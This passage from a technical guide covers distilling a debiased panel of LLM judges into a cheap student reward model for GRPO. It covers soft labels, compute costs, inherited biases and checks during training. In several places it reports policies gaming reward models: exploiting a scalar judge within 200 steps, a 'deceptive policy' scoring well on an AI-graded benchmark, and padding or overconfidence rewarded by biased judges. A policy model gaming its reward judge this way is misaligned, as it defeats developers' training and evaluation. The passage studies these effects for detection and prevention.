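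Strict filtering can still produce a good student. *CE-RM* (Hu, He and colleagues, 2026) trained a 4B pointwise judge on pairs from a public preference dataset. For each pair, the large model Qwen3-Max wrote three sets of grading criteria, then scored each answer three times under each set. The main training stage kept a pair only if, under at least one set, every score for the preferred answer was higher than every score for the other. About 5,700 of 12,000 pairs passed. If all 12,000 went through the full process, Qwen3-Max generated 252,000 outputs, or about 44 for each pair kept. The filter also relied on the dataset's preference labels, which fresh rollouts don't have.

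Song and colleagues also improved their judge, IRPM, by filtering its training data. The data were human preferences graded by strength, and leaving out the weakest raised average accuracy on two benchmarks from 70.7% to 72.9%. The training labels recorded only wins and losses, so a slight preference counted as much as a strong one. Soft labels would record the difference, but neither study compares using them with dropping weak preferences.

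Counting every conflict as a tie keeps the pair but treats a 5–1 split the same as a 3–3 split. The student must also be able to output ties. *Training LLM Judges from Language Feedback via Position-Selective Self-Distillation* (2026) notes that a pairwise judge's verdicts may include "tie" or "unclear", but its own judges can only answer A or B.

Averaging the six verdicts is the best default because it keeps the most information. A judge with strong position bias adds little information to an average over both orders, so the developer should store each verdict with its order and judge. If one judge turns out to choose the same position almost every time, the developer can then remove its verdicts without collecting new labels.

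No choice of label removes an error that all the judges share. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) warn in *REAL* that a student trained on systematically biased scores may learn to reproduce the bias.

### The loss for a soft label

A scalar student gives each answer a score, s. The pairwise logistic loss turns the gap between two scores into a probability that A is better, then compares it with the label q:

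loss = −q × ln σ(s_A − s_B) − (1 − q) × ln σ(s_B − s_A)

Here σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ), which converts any gap into a number between 0 and 1. With q = 1, this is the standard Bradley–Terry loss for training reward models.

Suppose five of six verdicts favour A, so q = 0.83, and the student scores A at 1.0 and B at 0.4. The gap is 0.6, so the student's probability for A is σ(0.6) = 0.65, and the loss is 0.54. The training update changes the gap in proportion to q minus the student's probability.

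| Treatment of the 5–1 result | q | Push on the gap | Gap that minimises the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drop | – | None | – |
| Tie | 0.5 | −0.15 (narrower) | 0 |
| Soft label | 0.83 | +0.19 (wider) | 1.61 |
| Majority vote | 1 | +0.35 (wider) | No limit |

The tie label pushes A's score towards B's even though five verdicts favoured A. The majority-vote label keeps pushing the scores apart however large the gap becomes. With the soft label, the push stops at a gap of ln(0.83/0.17) ≈ 1.6, where the student's probability for A matches A's share of the panel's votes.

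### Three kinds of student

The table shows the estimated compute for three students with 8 billion parameters each, using the text lengths of the running example. The generative student writes a 500-token critique before giving its score. GPU-hours are for a million rollouts on H100s at 40% utilization.

| Student | Calls per group of eight | Tokens per rollout | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scalar | 8 | 1,000 | 11 |
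| Pairwise, all pairs, one order, no reasoning | 28 | 7,000 | 79 |
| Generative, one answer at a time | 8 | 1,800 | 20 |

The figure for the generative student is optimistic because the student has to generate text. If the GPU processed one request at a time, the student would need about 680 hours.

#### Scalar reward model

Like any pointwise judge, a scalar student has no position bias, and its scores can't rank A above B, B above C, and C above A. But it can't explain a score or work through a calculation in writing before it grades. That may matter in a long training run, because in the experiment by Liu's group described earlier, policies got worse when their judges gave scores without reasoning.

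#### Pairwise model trained on swapped copies

A pairwise student can detect differences that separate scores miss, but it can also learn to favour the answer in one position. *JudgeLM* introduced swap augmentation to counter this bias. For each labelled pair, the training code adds a copy with the two answers and their GPT-4 scores swapped, which requires no new judge calls.

| 7B student, 3,500 labels | Without swapped copies | With swapped copies |
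|---|---|---|
| Agreement with GPT-4 | 75.9% | 76.5% |
| Same verdict in both orders | 73.5% | 78.9% |
| Changes that favour the first slot | 19.8% | 15.3% |
| Changes that favour the second slot | 6.7% | 5.8% |

The difference between the last two rows fell from 13.1 to 9.6 points, so about three quarters of the lean towards the first slot remained. Increasing the data to 100,000 labels, without swapped copies, reduced the difference more, to 7.2 points.

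Training on swapped copies corrects the student's position bias but not the teacher's. If GPT-4 chose an answer because it came first, both copies contain that mistake. Averaging the teacher's verdicts over both orders fixes this if both copies use the average. In the 5–1 example, the label for the first answer is 0.83 when A comes first and 0.17 when B does. Labeling each order with its own verdict would teach the student the teacher's position bias.

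*JudgeLM* also shows how much time a student model saves by skipping explanations. The model writes its scores first, so generation can stop before the explanation. On eight A100 GPUs, the 7B version judged 5,000 pairs in 3 minutes without explanations and 50 minutes with them.

#### Small generative judge

A small generative judge reasons about each answer separately and then scores it, so it needs as few calls as a scalar model. It is difficult to train on pairwise labels because each label records only which answer is better, not what score either one deserves.

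Song and colleagues solve this by comparing two sets of scores. For each labelled pair, the judge writes four critiques, each with a score, for the preferred answer and four for the rejected one. A score for the preferred answer earns +1 if it is above the rejected answer's average, and a score for the rejected answer earns +1 if it is below the preferred answer's average. All other scores earn −1.

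Suppose the preferred answer gets scores of 8, 7, 7 and 5, averaging 6.75, and the rejected one gets 7, 6, 6 and 5, averaging 6. The 5 for the preferred answer and the 7 for the rejected one earn −1, and the other six scores earn +1. GRPO then makes the critiques that led to the +1 scores more likely.

When the human label was "much better", the preferred answer had to win by an extra point. This margin raised average accuracy from 72.9% to 74.0%. A developer could set the margin according to how strongly a panel agreed. Rewarding the judge for the size of the gap between the two scores made training collapse, because the judge kept pushing its scores towards the extremes.

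The same study compares all three kinds of student. Each is a 32B model trained on the same 21,000 human preference pairs, so the results show how well each design learns from human preferences, but not how well it copies an expensive judge. Accuracy is the average over RM-Bench and JudgeBench. GPU-hours are the reported times multiplied by eight GPUs for training the judge and by 16 for the reinforcement learning run, eight of which are used for the policy.

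| Student | Accuracy | Training the judge | Reinforcement learning | Total GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scalar | 71.6% | 168 | 608 | 776 |
| Pairwise | 77.7% | 480 | 1,728 | 2,208 |
| Generative, one answer at a time | 77.1% | 656 | 752 | 1,408 |

The generative pointwise judge was almost as accurate as the pairwise one. It took 176 more GPU-hours to train but saved 976 during reinforcement learning, so it made up the difference after about 18% of the run. The scalar model used the least compute in both stages but was about six points less accurate. The timing test used RM-R1 as the pairwise judge, which may differ from the pairwise model in the accuracy column.

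The CE-RM judge writes its grading criteria from the prompt alone and applies them to every answer in the group. A group of eight therefore takes nine outputs, one for the criteria and one for each answer. When Qwen3-Max used shared criteria instead of scoring directly, its accuracy rose by 0.6 points on a test with two answers per prompt, 3.1 points on a test with four, and 3.2 points on a test with six.

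Hu and colleagues trained the judge in two stages. It first copied about 2,200 of Qwen3-Max's written evaluations, choosing the one with the median score when there were three. Reinforcement learning on the 5,700 pairs then rewarded criteria and evaluations that ranked the preferred answer higher. They used the finished judge to train Qwen3-8B for 250 steps, in groups of eight:

| Source of rewards | Arena-Hard | Version 2, hard prompts | Version 2, creative writing |
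|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 66.5 | 9.8 | 14.4 |
| CompassJudger1, 32B | 74.7 | 13.6 | 39.4 |
| Small judge without shared criteria | 72.1 | 13.5 | 39.9 |
| CE-RM, 4B | 77.6 | 18.2 | 49.1 |

Training with a 4B judge produced a policy that scored higher on Arena-Hard than training with a judge eight times its size. But an AI judge also grades Arena-Hard, and the deceptive policy in the experiment on reasoning length scored very well on the benchmark's creative-writing part too. The run was also too short to show whether the policy would eventually exploit the 4B judge.

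If the teachers score answers instead of comparing them, the student can learn from their average score. *REAL* bases the reward on the squared distance between the label and the student's probability-weighted score. With a label of 5, a prediction of 4 earns more than a prediction of 1, while a reward for exact matches would be the same for both. A 7B judge trained with *REAL* had an average correlation of 0.68 with the reference scores on four benchmarks, compared with 0.64 for one trained on exact matches. The label can be a fraction, so a panel's scores of 4, 5 and 5 can be averaged to 4.67.

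A developer may also want to reward the student for several things at once, such as matching the panel and giving the same verdict in both orders. *JudgePanel* (2026) normalises each reward separately before adding them, so that a reward with a wide range doesn't dominate the sum.

### Validating the student within groups

The validation set should contain whole groups from prompts held out of the student's training, because a student can rank answers to different prompts well and still rank the answers within a group badly. The main measure is how often the student and the panel rank a pair of rollouts in the same order, reported separately for close and clear pairs.

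*From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026) suggests two further checks, which need no new verdicts: the share of pairs in a group with identical rewards, and the share of groups in which all rewards are identical. In one of its examples, six rollouts get a reward of 0.8, one gets 0.6 and one gets 0. Fifteen of the 28 pairs (54%) are tied, but the group still provides a training signal.

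These checks are most useful for generative students, which give round scores. The 32B IRPM judge tied on 8.2% of benchmark pairs when it scored each answer once, 2.3% when it averaged two scores per answer, and 0.47% when it averaged eight. Averaging two scores also raised its accuracy from 77.2% to 79.6%, but doubled the compute. A scalar student almost never gives tied scores, even when it can't reliably rank the two answers, so a low tie rate doesn't show that it is accurate.

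### When distillation pays for itself

Distillation has a fixed cost at the start and saves something on every rollout after that:

break-even rollouts = (labelling + training) / (direct judging per rollout − student per rollout)

Counting only calls to the expensive panel, the reward model breaks even after 600,000 / 21 ≈ 28,600 rollouts. The running example reaches that point within 15 steps, at 2,000 rollouts per step. At the Claude Sonnet 5.5 prices used earlier, the labels cost $8,400, while judging a million rollouts directly costs $294,000. The half-price rate for requests that can wait would cut the labelling cost to $4,200.

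The saving is less certain when the developer hosts the judges, because training the student can take more GPU time than labelling the data. *REAL* lists 100 GPU-hours to train its own 7B judge, 100 for another 7B judge and 800 for a third. The three were trained on different GPUs, and one of the 100-hour figures excludes the time to generate training text. A 32B judge took 500 GPU-hours to train.

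The next table applies the low and high 7B figures to the panel in the running example, where the scalar student uses 11 GPU-hours per million rollouts. It treats all GPU-hours as equal, although most of the reported hours are for chips older than the H100.

| | Panel at 40% utilization | Panel handling one request at a time |
|---|---|---|
| Judging a million rollouts directly | 450 GPU-hours | 9,000 GPU-hours |
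| Labelling 100,000 pairs | 13 GPU-hours | 257 GPU-hours |
| Break-even, 100 GPU-hours of training | 257,000 rollouts | 40,000 rollouts |
| Break-even, 800 GPU-hours of training | 1,850,000 rollouts | 118,000 rollouts |

If the judges are efficient and the student takes a lot of compute to train, distillation would use more compute than it saves on a run of a million rollouts, even though it needs 35 times fewer panel calls. A scalar student should take less time to train than the generative judges in *REAL*. By the rule of six operations per parameter per token, one pass over 100,000 pairs takes an 8B model about 7 H100-hours. Real training can take far longer than this estimate. Song and colleagues needed 168 GPU-hours to train a 32B scalar model on only 21,000 pairs.

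The factor of 35 also depends on which judging scheme the developer would otherwise use. A single judge that compares each pair once, in a planned order, makes 3.5 calls per rollout. Compared with that scheme, a reward model that needs 600,000 labelling calls saves calls only after about 171,000 rollouts, not counting the compute used to train it.

### Refreshing the student

A refresh labels new rollouts and trains the student further on them, so the student keeps up with the changing policy. The survey *Reinforcement Learning in GUI Agents* (2026) describes WebRL, a system for web tasks that for this reason trains its reward model on the current policy's attempts. The survey still calls keeping a judge reliable under sustained training an open challenge.

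The table shows how refreshes change the break-even point, assuming that the panel runs at 40% utilization and that training on 100,000 pairs takes 100 GPU-hours, with proportionally less time for smaller sets.

| Schedule | Panel calls | Break-even in calls | Break-even in GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| No refresh | 600,000 | 29,000 rollouts | 257,000 rollouts |
| One refresh with 100,000 pairs | 1,200,000 | 57,000 | 514,000 |
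| Four refreshes with 100,000 pairs | 3,000,000 | 143,000 | 1,290,000 |
| Four refreshes with 20,000 pairs | 1,080,000 | 51,000 | 463,000 |

Repeating a round of labelling and training saves compute only if the rounds are further apart than the break-even point. If a full refresh takes as much compute as judging 257,000 rollouts with the panel, a developer who refreshes every 200,000 rollouts would use less compute by keeping it. Smaller refreshes avoid this problem, and they can start from the existing student instead of the original model.

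There is little evidence on how often to refresh the student. In the study of natural-language feedback mentioned earlier, policies began to exploit a scalar model within 200 steps every time, which suggests a first refresh well before then. A fixed schedule may still be too slow for one run and more frequent than necessary for another. The random audit described for routing is a better guide to when a refresh is needed. Checking 1,000 recent pairs in both orders with the full panel costs $84, and the developer can refresh the student when its agreement with the panel falls clearly below its level at validation.

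The audited pairs can go straight into the next training set, along with a sample of the old ones. Without the old pairs, the student may again make an error that earlier training had corrected, and the policy could return to exploiting it. The new student's scores may also fall in a different range. This doesn't affect GRPO's advantages as long as the same version scores every rollout in a group, so the training code should switch versions between steps.

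## Checking whether the cheap model kept the debiasing

Suppose a student ranks 85% of held-out pairs the same way as the debiased panel. The other 15% might be random mistakes, or mostly pairs where the student chose the longer answer. Random mistakes only add noise to the rewards, but a preference for long answers trains the policy to pad its answers. The agreement rate is 85% in both cases, so the developer needs to measure the student's biases separately.

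### Which biases can reach the student

A scalar student scores one answer at a time, so it has no position bias of its own, but the teacher's position bias can still make the student's training labels less accurate. If the order of each labelled pair is random, the teacher's preference for one slot is equally likely to help or hurt either answer, so it adds noise to the labels but no pattern for the student to learn.

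More labels can average this noise out, but how many are needed depends on the judge. To show the preference for the better answer equally clearly, a judge like GPT-4o-mini would need nearly twice as many labels as a judge with no order effect, and a judge like Claude Haiku 4.5 would need about 600 times as many. These figures come from a statistical model, not from a trained student, and assume the order effects estimated earlier, one label per pair and an answer that is moderately better than the other.

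The order of the answers in each pair also has to be unrelated to any feature the student can detect in them. If the labelling code lists rollouts in the order they finish, the shorter one comes first in nearly every pair. A judge that picks the first of two equally good answers 60% of the time would then pick the shorter one about 60% of the time. The student would learn to prefer short answers, even though the judge has no length bias.

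Scalar models can also respond to the order of items within a single answer. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) varied the position of the correct option in lists of choices and found position effects in all five reward models they tested, with deviations of 2% to 28% between positions. A student might therefore score a list of three recommendations differently if the policy reordered them.

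Order swapping and a panel of judges don't remove a preference for length, style or a certain model's writing from the labels if all the judges share it, so the student can learn that preference.

### What students inherit from a teacher

A teacher model's preference for its own writing can pass to a student model. In *Assistant-Guided Mitigation of Teacher Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2025) trained copies of Mistral-7B on verdicts and written feedback from either GPT-4 or GPT-3.5. They then tested the students on pairs of answers from the OffsetBias dataset. In every pair, GPT-4 had written a deliberately flawed answer, such as one that was off-topic or contained factual errors, and another model had written the better one.

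| Teacher | Accuracy on MT-Bench | Accuracy on OffsetBias | OffsetBias, trained only on labels both teachers agreed on |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 57.1% | 32.2% | – |
| GPT-3.5 | 69.5% | 26.9% | 23.0% |
| GPT-4 | 70.0% | 18.2% | 18.0% |

The two students were about equally accurate on MT-Bench, but the one trained by GPT-4 chose GPT-4's flawed answer 82% of the time. The untrained model already chose the flawed answer 68% of the time, so much of this weakness existed before training. The test also can't fully separate a preference for GPT-4's text from a preference for polished writing, because GPT-4 wrote its flawed answers to look convincing.

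The last column shows that fair labels may not be enough. When the training set included only pairs that both teachers had labeled the same way, the students could differ only because of the feedback they had learned to write, yet a 5-point gap remained. The gap was 8.7 points with all the labels, so Liu and colleagues conclude that labels and feedback both carry the bias. Their second training set doesn't support the conclusion about labels, because keeping only agreed labels widened the gap there from 6.1 to 7.3 points.

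A generative student might learn the teacher's preferences from its critiques even if the panel has corrected every label. This risk doesn't apply to a scalar student that learns only from verdicts. In the cases that Liu and colleagues examined, GPT-4's feedback emphasized citations and depth of knowledge, and the student then praised those qualities in answers that missed the point. A developer can't simply leave out the critiques, because in the experiment on reasoning length, judges trained without the teacher's reasoning produced worse policies.

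Liu and colleagues reduced the bias with the help of a second, smaller model. They filtered out pairs without a clear difference in quality, then had the smaller model list the serious flaws in both answers and rewrite GPT-4's feedback based on those flaws. Accuracy on OffsetBias rose from 18.2% to 39.1%, compared with 27.4% from filtering alone and 33.5% from rewriting the feedback alone. Even the best result is below the 50% expected from random guessing, and it depended heavily on how strict the filter was. Accuracy was 27.7% with a looser filter and 23.9% with a stricter one.

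### Shortcuts that fair labels leave open

A student can become biased even when its labels are fair. Suppose the longer answer really is better in 65% of the labelled pairs, because thorough answers tend to be longer. A student that always chose the longer answer would match 65% of the labels. A trained student learns much more than that, but on pairs where it can't assess the content, favouring the longer answer still reduces its training loss. It would then prefer the longer of two equally good answers, even though the debiased judge would not. Closing this gap requires enough labelled pairs in which the longer answer loses.

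The student can also pick up shortcuts from its base model. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) trained reward models from Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 2 2B on the same preference data with the same settings. They had each model score every word in its vocabulary as an answer to questions such as what the greatest thing ever is. Llama-based models ranked words about personal achievement and freedom higher, while Gemma-based models did so for words about love and relationships.

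During training on about 77,000 pairs, the gap narrowed for the first third and then stopped narrowing. With another dataset, closing the gap took roughly 100,000 pairs or more. Reward models based on Qwen still differed from both other families after 100,000 pairs. The 100,000 labels in the running example may therefore be too few to override the biases the student had before training on them.

These numbers come from one-word answers about values, which are very different from a padded explanation of a lease, so they may not apply to length or formatting. A developer can check whether the base model affects length bias by training two students from different base models on the same labels. If one favours long answers much more than the other, the base model is a likely cause.

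### What accuracy scores hide

The most direct test would be to train one student model on a judge's raw verdicts and an identical one on its debiased verdicts, then compare their biases. A limited search found no published experiment of this kind, so developers have no figure for how much debiasing usually survives distillation.

Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026) provide the closest evidence in *Toward robust LLM-based judges*. They changed the training pairs instead of the verdicts, training the same scalar student, based on Qwen2.5-7B, with and without extra losing answers. GPT-4o wrote most of these answers to contain subtle errors and a feature that judges tend to overrate, such as length, citations or a confident tone.

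To test the students, they took pairs of answers with known human preferences and had Gemini 2.0 Flash rewrite both, adding the feature to the worse answer and removing it from the better one. The bias sensitivity rate for each feature is the share of originally correct verdicts that become wrong after the rewrite.

| Training data | Accuracy, original pairs | Accuracy, rewritten pairs | Bias sensitivity rate |
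|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary pairs | 77.0% | 56.9% | 33.3% |
| With the extra losing answers | 75.9% | 77.7% | 14.4% |

The extra answers cut the rate by more than half with little loss of accuracy. But training and testing used the same features, so the student might do worse with a feature it hasn't seen. The student was slightly more accurate on the rewritten pairs than on the originals, which may mean that it had started to penalize answers for having the features. Another possible reason is that Zhou and colleagues discarded rewritten pairs when Gemini 2.5 Pro no longer picked the better answer, which probably removed some difficult ones.

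Their results also show why accuracy can't replace a bias test. Two public reward models, Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct-RM-RB2, were both right on about 83% of the original pairs, but their bias sensitivity rates were 11.4% and 23.3%. The real difference in bias may be larger. The rewrite turned 288 of Skywork's correct verdicts wrong and 243 of its wrong verdicts correct, a net loss of 45 out of 3,004, compared with 427 for the other model. Much of Skywork's 11.4% may therefore be random change, which the rate counts as bias because it ignores verdicts that went from wrong to correct.

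Training against a bias can also reverse it. Fein and colleagues tested reward models on school mathematics problems, each with three answers: a concise correct one, a wordy correct one and an incorrect one. An older model gave wordy answers higher scores. Several newer models, whose developers had tried to remove length bias, gave wordy answers lower scores and sometimes scored a concise wrong answer above a wordy correct one.

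Average accuracy can stay the same during such a reversal. In *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention*, Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida (2026) applied an existing length correction to the reward model FsfairX and tested the corrected model on RM-Bench. Accuracy rose from 49.8% to 80.1% on the hard pairs, where the more elaborate answer is worse, and fell from 88.4% to 59.6% on the easy pairs, where the more elaborate answer is better. Overall accuracy stayed at 71.3%.

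### A test with matched answers

A developer can measure what the student kept by giving the same matched answers to three judges: the raw judge (one model, one order), the debiased judge (for example, the panel in both orders) and the student. For length, the steps are:

1. Take 1,000 prompts that the student hasn't seen in training, and pick two rollouts, A and B, from the same group for each.
2. Write a short and a long version of each rollout with the same content.
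3. Have people read a sample of the versions, and discard any whose content has changed. An AI checker can screen the rest, but it may have the bias under test.
4. Compare long A with short B, then short A with long B.
5. Subtract the percentage of comparisons that the shorter answer wins from the percentage that the longer one wins. Ties count for neither.

A judge whose choices depend only on content picks the same rollout both times, so the longer answer wins once and loses once, and the result is zero. Comparing the long and short versions of a single rollout would be simpler, but it would exaggerate the bias of a scalar student, which almost never gives tied scores. If the student scored every long version just 0.01 higher, this test would show a 100-point bias toward length.

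The same steps work for style, with one version in plain prose and the other in markdown. To test the effect of a stated source, one version names a source for its claims and the other doesn't. A preference for a certain model's text can depend on phrasing alone, so the teacher can paraphrase one version and an unrelated model can paraphrase the other.

This last test should also include a control judge from a third model family. *A Statistical Framework for Auditing Behavioral Dependence and Induced Bias* (2026) reviews evidence that student models keep detectable traces of their teachers, so a control judge related to the teacher might share the preference and make that preference look normal.

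A pairwise student also needs a test for position bias. *The Judge Can Debias Itself* (2026) reports how often a judge gives the same verdict when the two responses are swapped. Both position bias and random variation lower that figure, so the developer should also record which position the changed verdicts favour.

#### Bias retention

The three measurements combine into one number:

bias retention = (raw − student) / (raw − debiased)

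Retention, the share of the judge's debiasing that the student keeps, is a measure devised for this reference, not an established one. Suppose the raw judge prefers longer answers by 12 points, the debiased judge by 3 and the student by 8. Debiasing reduced the judge's preference by 9 points, and the student's preference is 4 points below the raw judge's. Retention is therefore 4/9, or 0.44, which means the student lost more than half of the improvement.

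| Student's preference for longer answers | Retention | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| 15 points | −0.33 | More biased than the raw judge |
| 12 points | 0 | None of the debiasing survived |
| 8 points | 0.44 | Less than half survived |
| 3 points | 1.00 | All of it survived |
| 0 points | 1.33 | No length preference at all |
| −4 points | 1.78 | Overcorrected, and now favours shorter answers |

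A higher number is therefore not always better, and the developer should report the three preferences next to the ratio.

The ratio is also much less precise than the measurements used to calculate it. Suppose the longer answer wins both comparisons for 20% of prompts and the shorter one wins both for 8%. With 1,000 prompts, the margin of error on this 12-point preference is about 3 points. If the other two measurements have similar errors, the true retention could be anywhere from about 0 to 0.9 when the estimate is 0.44. With 4,000 prompts, the range narrows to about 0.2 to 0.7.

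If debiasing barely changed the judge, the ratio's denominator is close to zero and the result means little. This is likely for style, because swapping the order of the answers doesn't remove a preference for markdown. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026), which tests judges for an AI dental hygiene coach, flags a bias only if the judge differs from a control judge in the predicted direction and the 95% bootstrap interval for the difference excludes zero. A bootstrap interval comes from repeating the calculation on thousands of random resamples of the data. A developer can apply the same rule to the difference between the raw and debiased judges, and calculate retention only if that difference passes.

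With a panel of three judges and both orders, testing 1,000 prompts takes 12,000 calls, which cost $168 at the running example's prices. These calls include the raw verdicts. Testing 4,000 prompts costs $672 per feature, not counting the rewriting.

For a scalar student, the developer should also measure how much the score rises from the short version to the long one, and divide that by the typical standard deviation of scores within a group. If padding adds 0.3 and the standard deviation is 0.6, a padded rollout gains roughly half a unit of advantage in GRPO. A win rate measures only how often padding decides a comparison, so the developer needs this ratio to see how strongly the student rewards padding.

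### Checks during training

A student that passes this test before training can still fail later, because the policy will write answers unlike those in the test. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) prove in *Reward Bias Substitution* that a better fixed test set doesn't solve this problem. They construct four cases that differ only in the policy at the start of training. The reward model, bias correction and test data are the same, so any score computed on those data is identical in all four cases. After training, the correction has worked in one case. In another, it has worked but also moved some of the bias to a different feature. In the remaining two, the policy is worse, in one because the bias moved and in the other because the correction went too far.

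They also produced such a shift in a real training run. They trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct with GRPO for 600 steps and subtracted a per-token penalty from the reward, with four runs at each of three penalty strengths. With the strongest penalty, answers averaged 170 tokens, down from 204 with no penalty. The policy's stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84, while its accuracy on open trivia questions fell from 56% to 41%. Multiple-choice accuracy didn't change, so a developer who tracked only length and a multiple-choice benchmark would have considered the penalty a success. The shift probably happened because shorter answers have less room for hedging and reward models tend to score confident answers higher.

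Pooling answers to different prompts can hide a bias too. Lamparth and colleagues tested a published length correction on five reward models. Across all prompts together, the average strength of the correlation between length and reward fell from 0.32 to 0.04. But when only answers to the same prompt were compared, four of the five corrected models favoured shorter answers, and three of those four had a stronger length bias than before. GRPO compares answers to the same prompt, so the correlation within each prompt's group is the relevant one to measure.

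The developer can run the first check before any training. The policy generates 64 answers to each of 500 prompts, and the student selects the one it scores highest for each prompt. This imitates what training will reinforce and takes less than one GPU-hour at the running example's rates, assuming 40% utilization. The developer compares the selected answers with the policy's average answers for length, formatting, stated confidence and agreement with the user. The debiased judge then compares each selected answer with a random one from the same prompt, which costs $42 for a panel of three that judges each pair in both orders. If the selected answers are much longer but the panel doesn't choose them more often than the random ones, the student is likely to push the policy towards padding.

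Lamparth and colleagues recommend running such checks with at least two policies from different model families. A developer with a single policy needs to run the check only with that policy, but should repeat it before using the student to train another model.

During the run, the developer should repeat three measurements at several checkpoints:

- **The matched-answer test**, with new versions made from current rollouts.
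- **The average features of the rollouts**, including some that nobody has tried to correct. A steady rise in confidence or flattery can reveal a bias that has moved.
- **Progress according to the debiased judge.** It compares current rollouts with those from the previous checkpoint on the same 400 prompts. This costs about $34 with the panel and measures the win rate to within about 5 points.

The first check should come after 50 to 100 steps, since policies can start exploiting a scalar student within 200 steps. Measuring agreement on the original validation set can't replace this check, because judges with similar agreement led to very different policies in the experiment on reasoning length.

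### When to relabel and when to return to the expensive judge

No published study gives tested limits for these measurements. The limits below are reasonable starting points for a developer to adjust.

| Result | Response |
|---|---|
| The student's preference is at least 5 points from the debiased judge's at two checkpoints in a row | Label new rollouts, include pairs in which the favoured feature loses, and retrain the student |
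| The student matches the debiased judge, but both clearly favour the same feature | Change the judge or its input before buying more labels |
| The student's scores rise, but the debiased judge no longer prefers the newer rollouts | Return to the last checkpoint that it did prefer, and use its rewards until a new student passes the tests |
| The retrained student fails in the same way | Keep the expensive judge for the rest of the run |

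The first row requires two checkpoints because, with 1,000 prompts, a 5-point difference is only slightly larger than chance could produce. The same rule applies in both directions, so a student that has started to penalize long answers also needs new labels. The problem in the third row needs a faster response because every further update may reinforce the wrong answers. An early plateau can also mean that the policy has stopped improving for ordinary reasons. Reading some of the highest-scoring rollouts will usually show which explanation is right.

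Before relabelling, a developer can try to remove a simple bias from the student directly. Fein and colleagues calculated a "length direction" by taking the difference between a reward model's average internal representation of wordy answers and its average for concise ones. They subtracted that direction from the representation of every new answer before the model scored it. When five reward models each chose the best of 64 answers, the average strength of the correlation between length and reward fell from 0.10 to 0.04, and the quality of the chosen answers, adjusted for length, improved for four of the five. The method needs no new verdicts. It didn't work for a tendency to agree with the user, and Fein and colleagues expect it not to work for a preference for certain models' writing either. An edited student has to pass all the tests again, because the correction may have moved the bias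 to another feature.

Frequent repairs are also a reason to return to the original judge, even if each new student passes its tests. The student no longer saves compute once full repairs come closer together than the break-even point calculated earlier.
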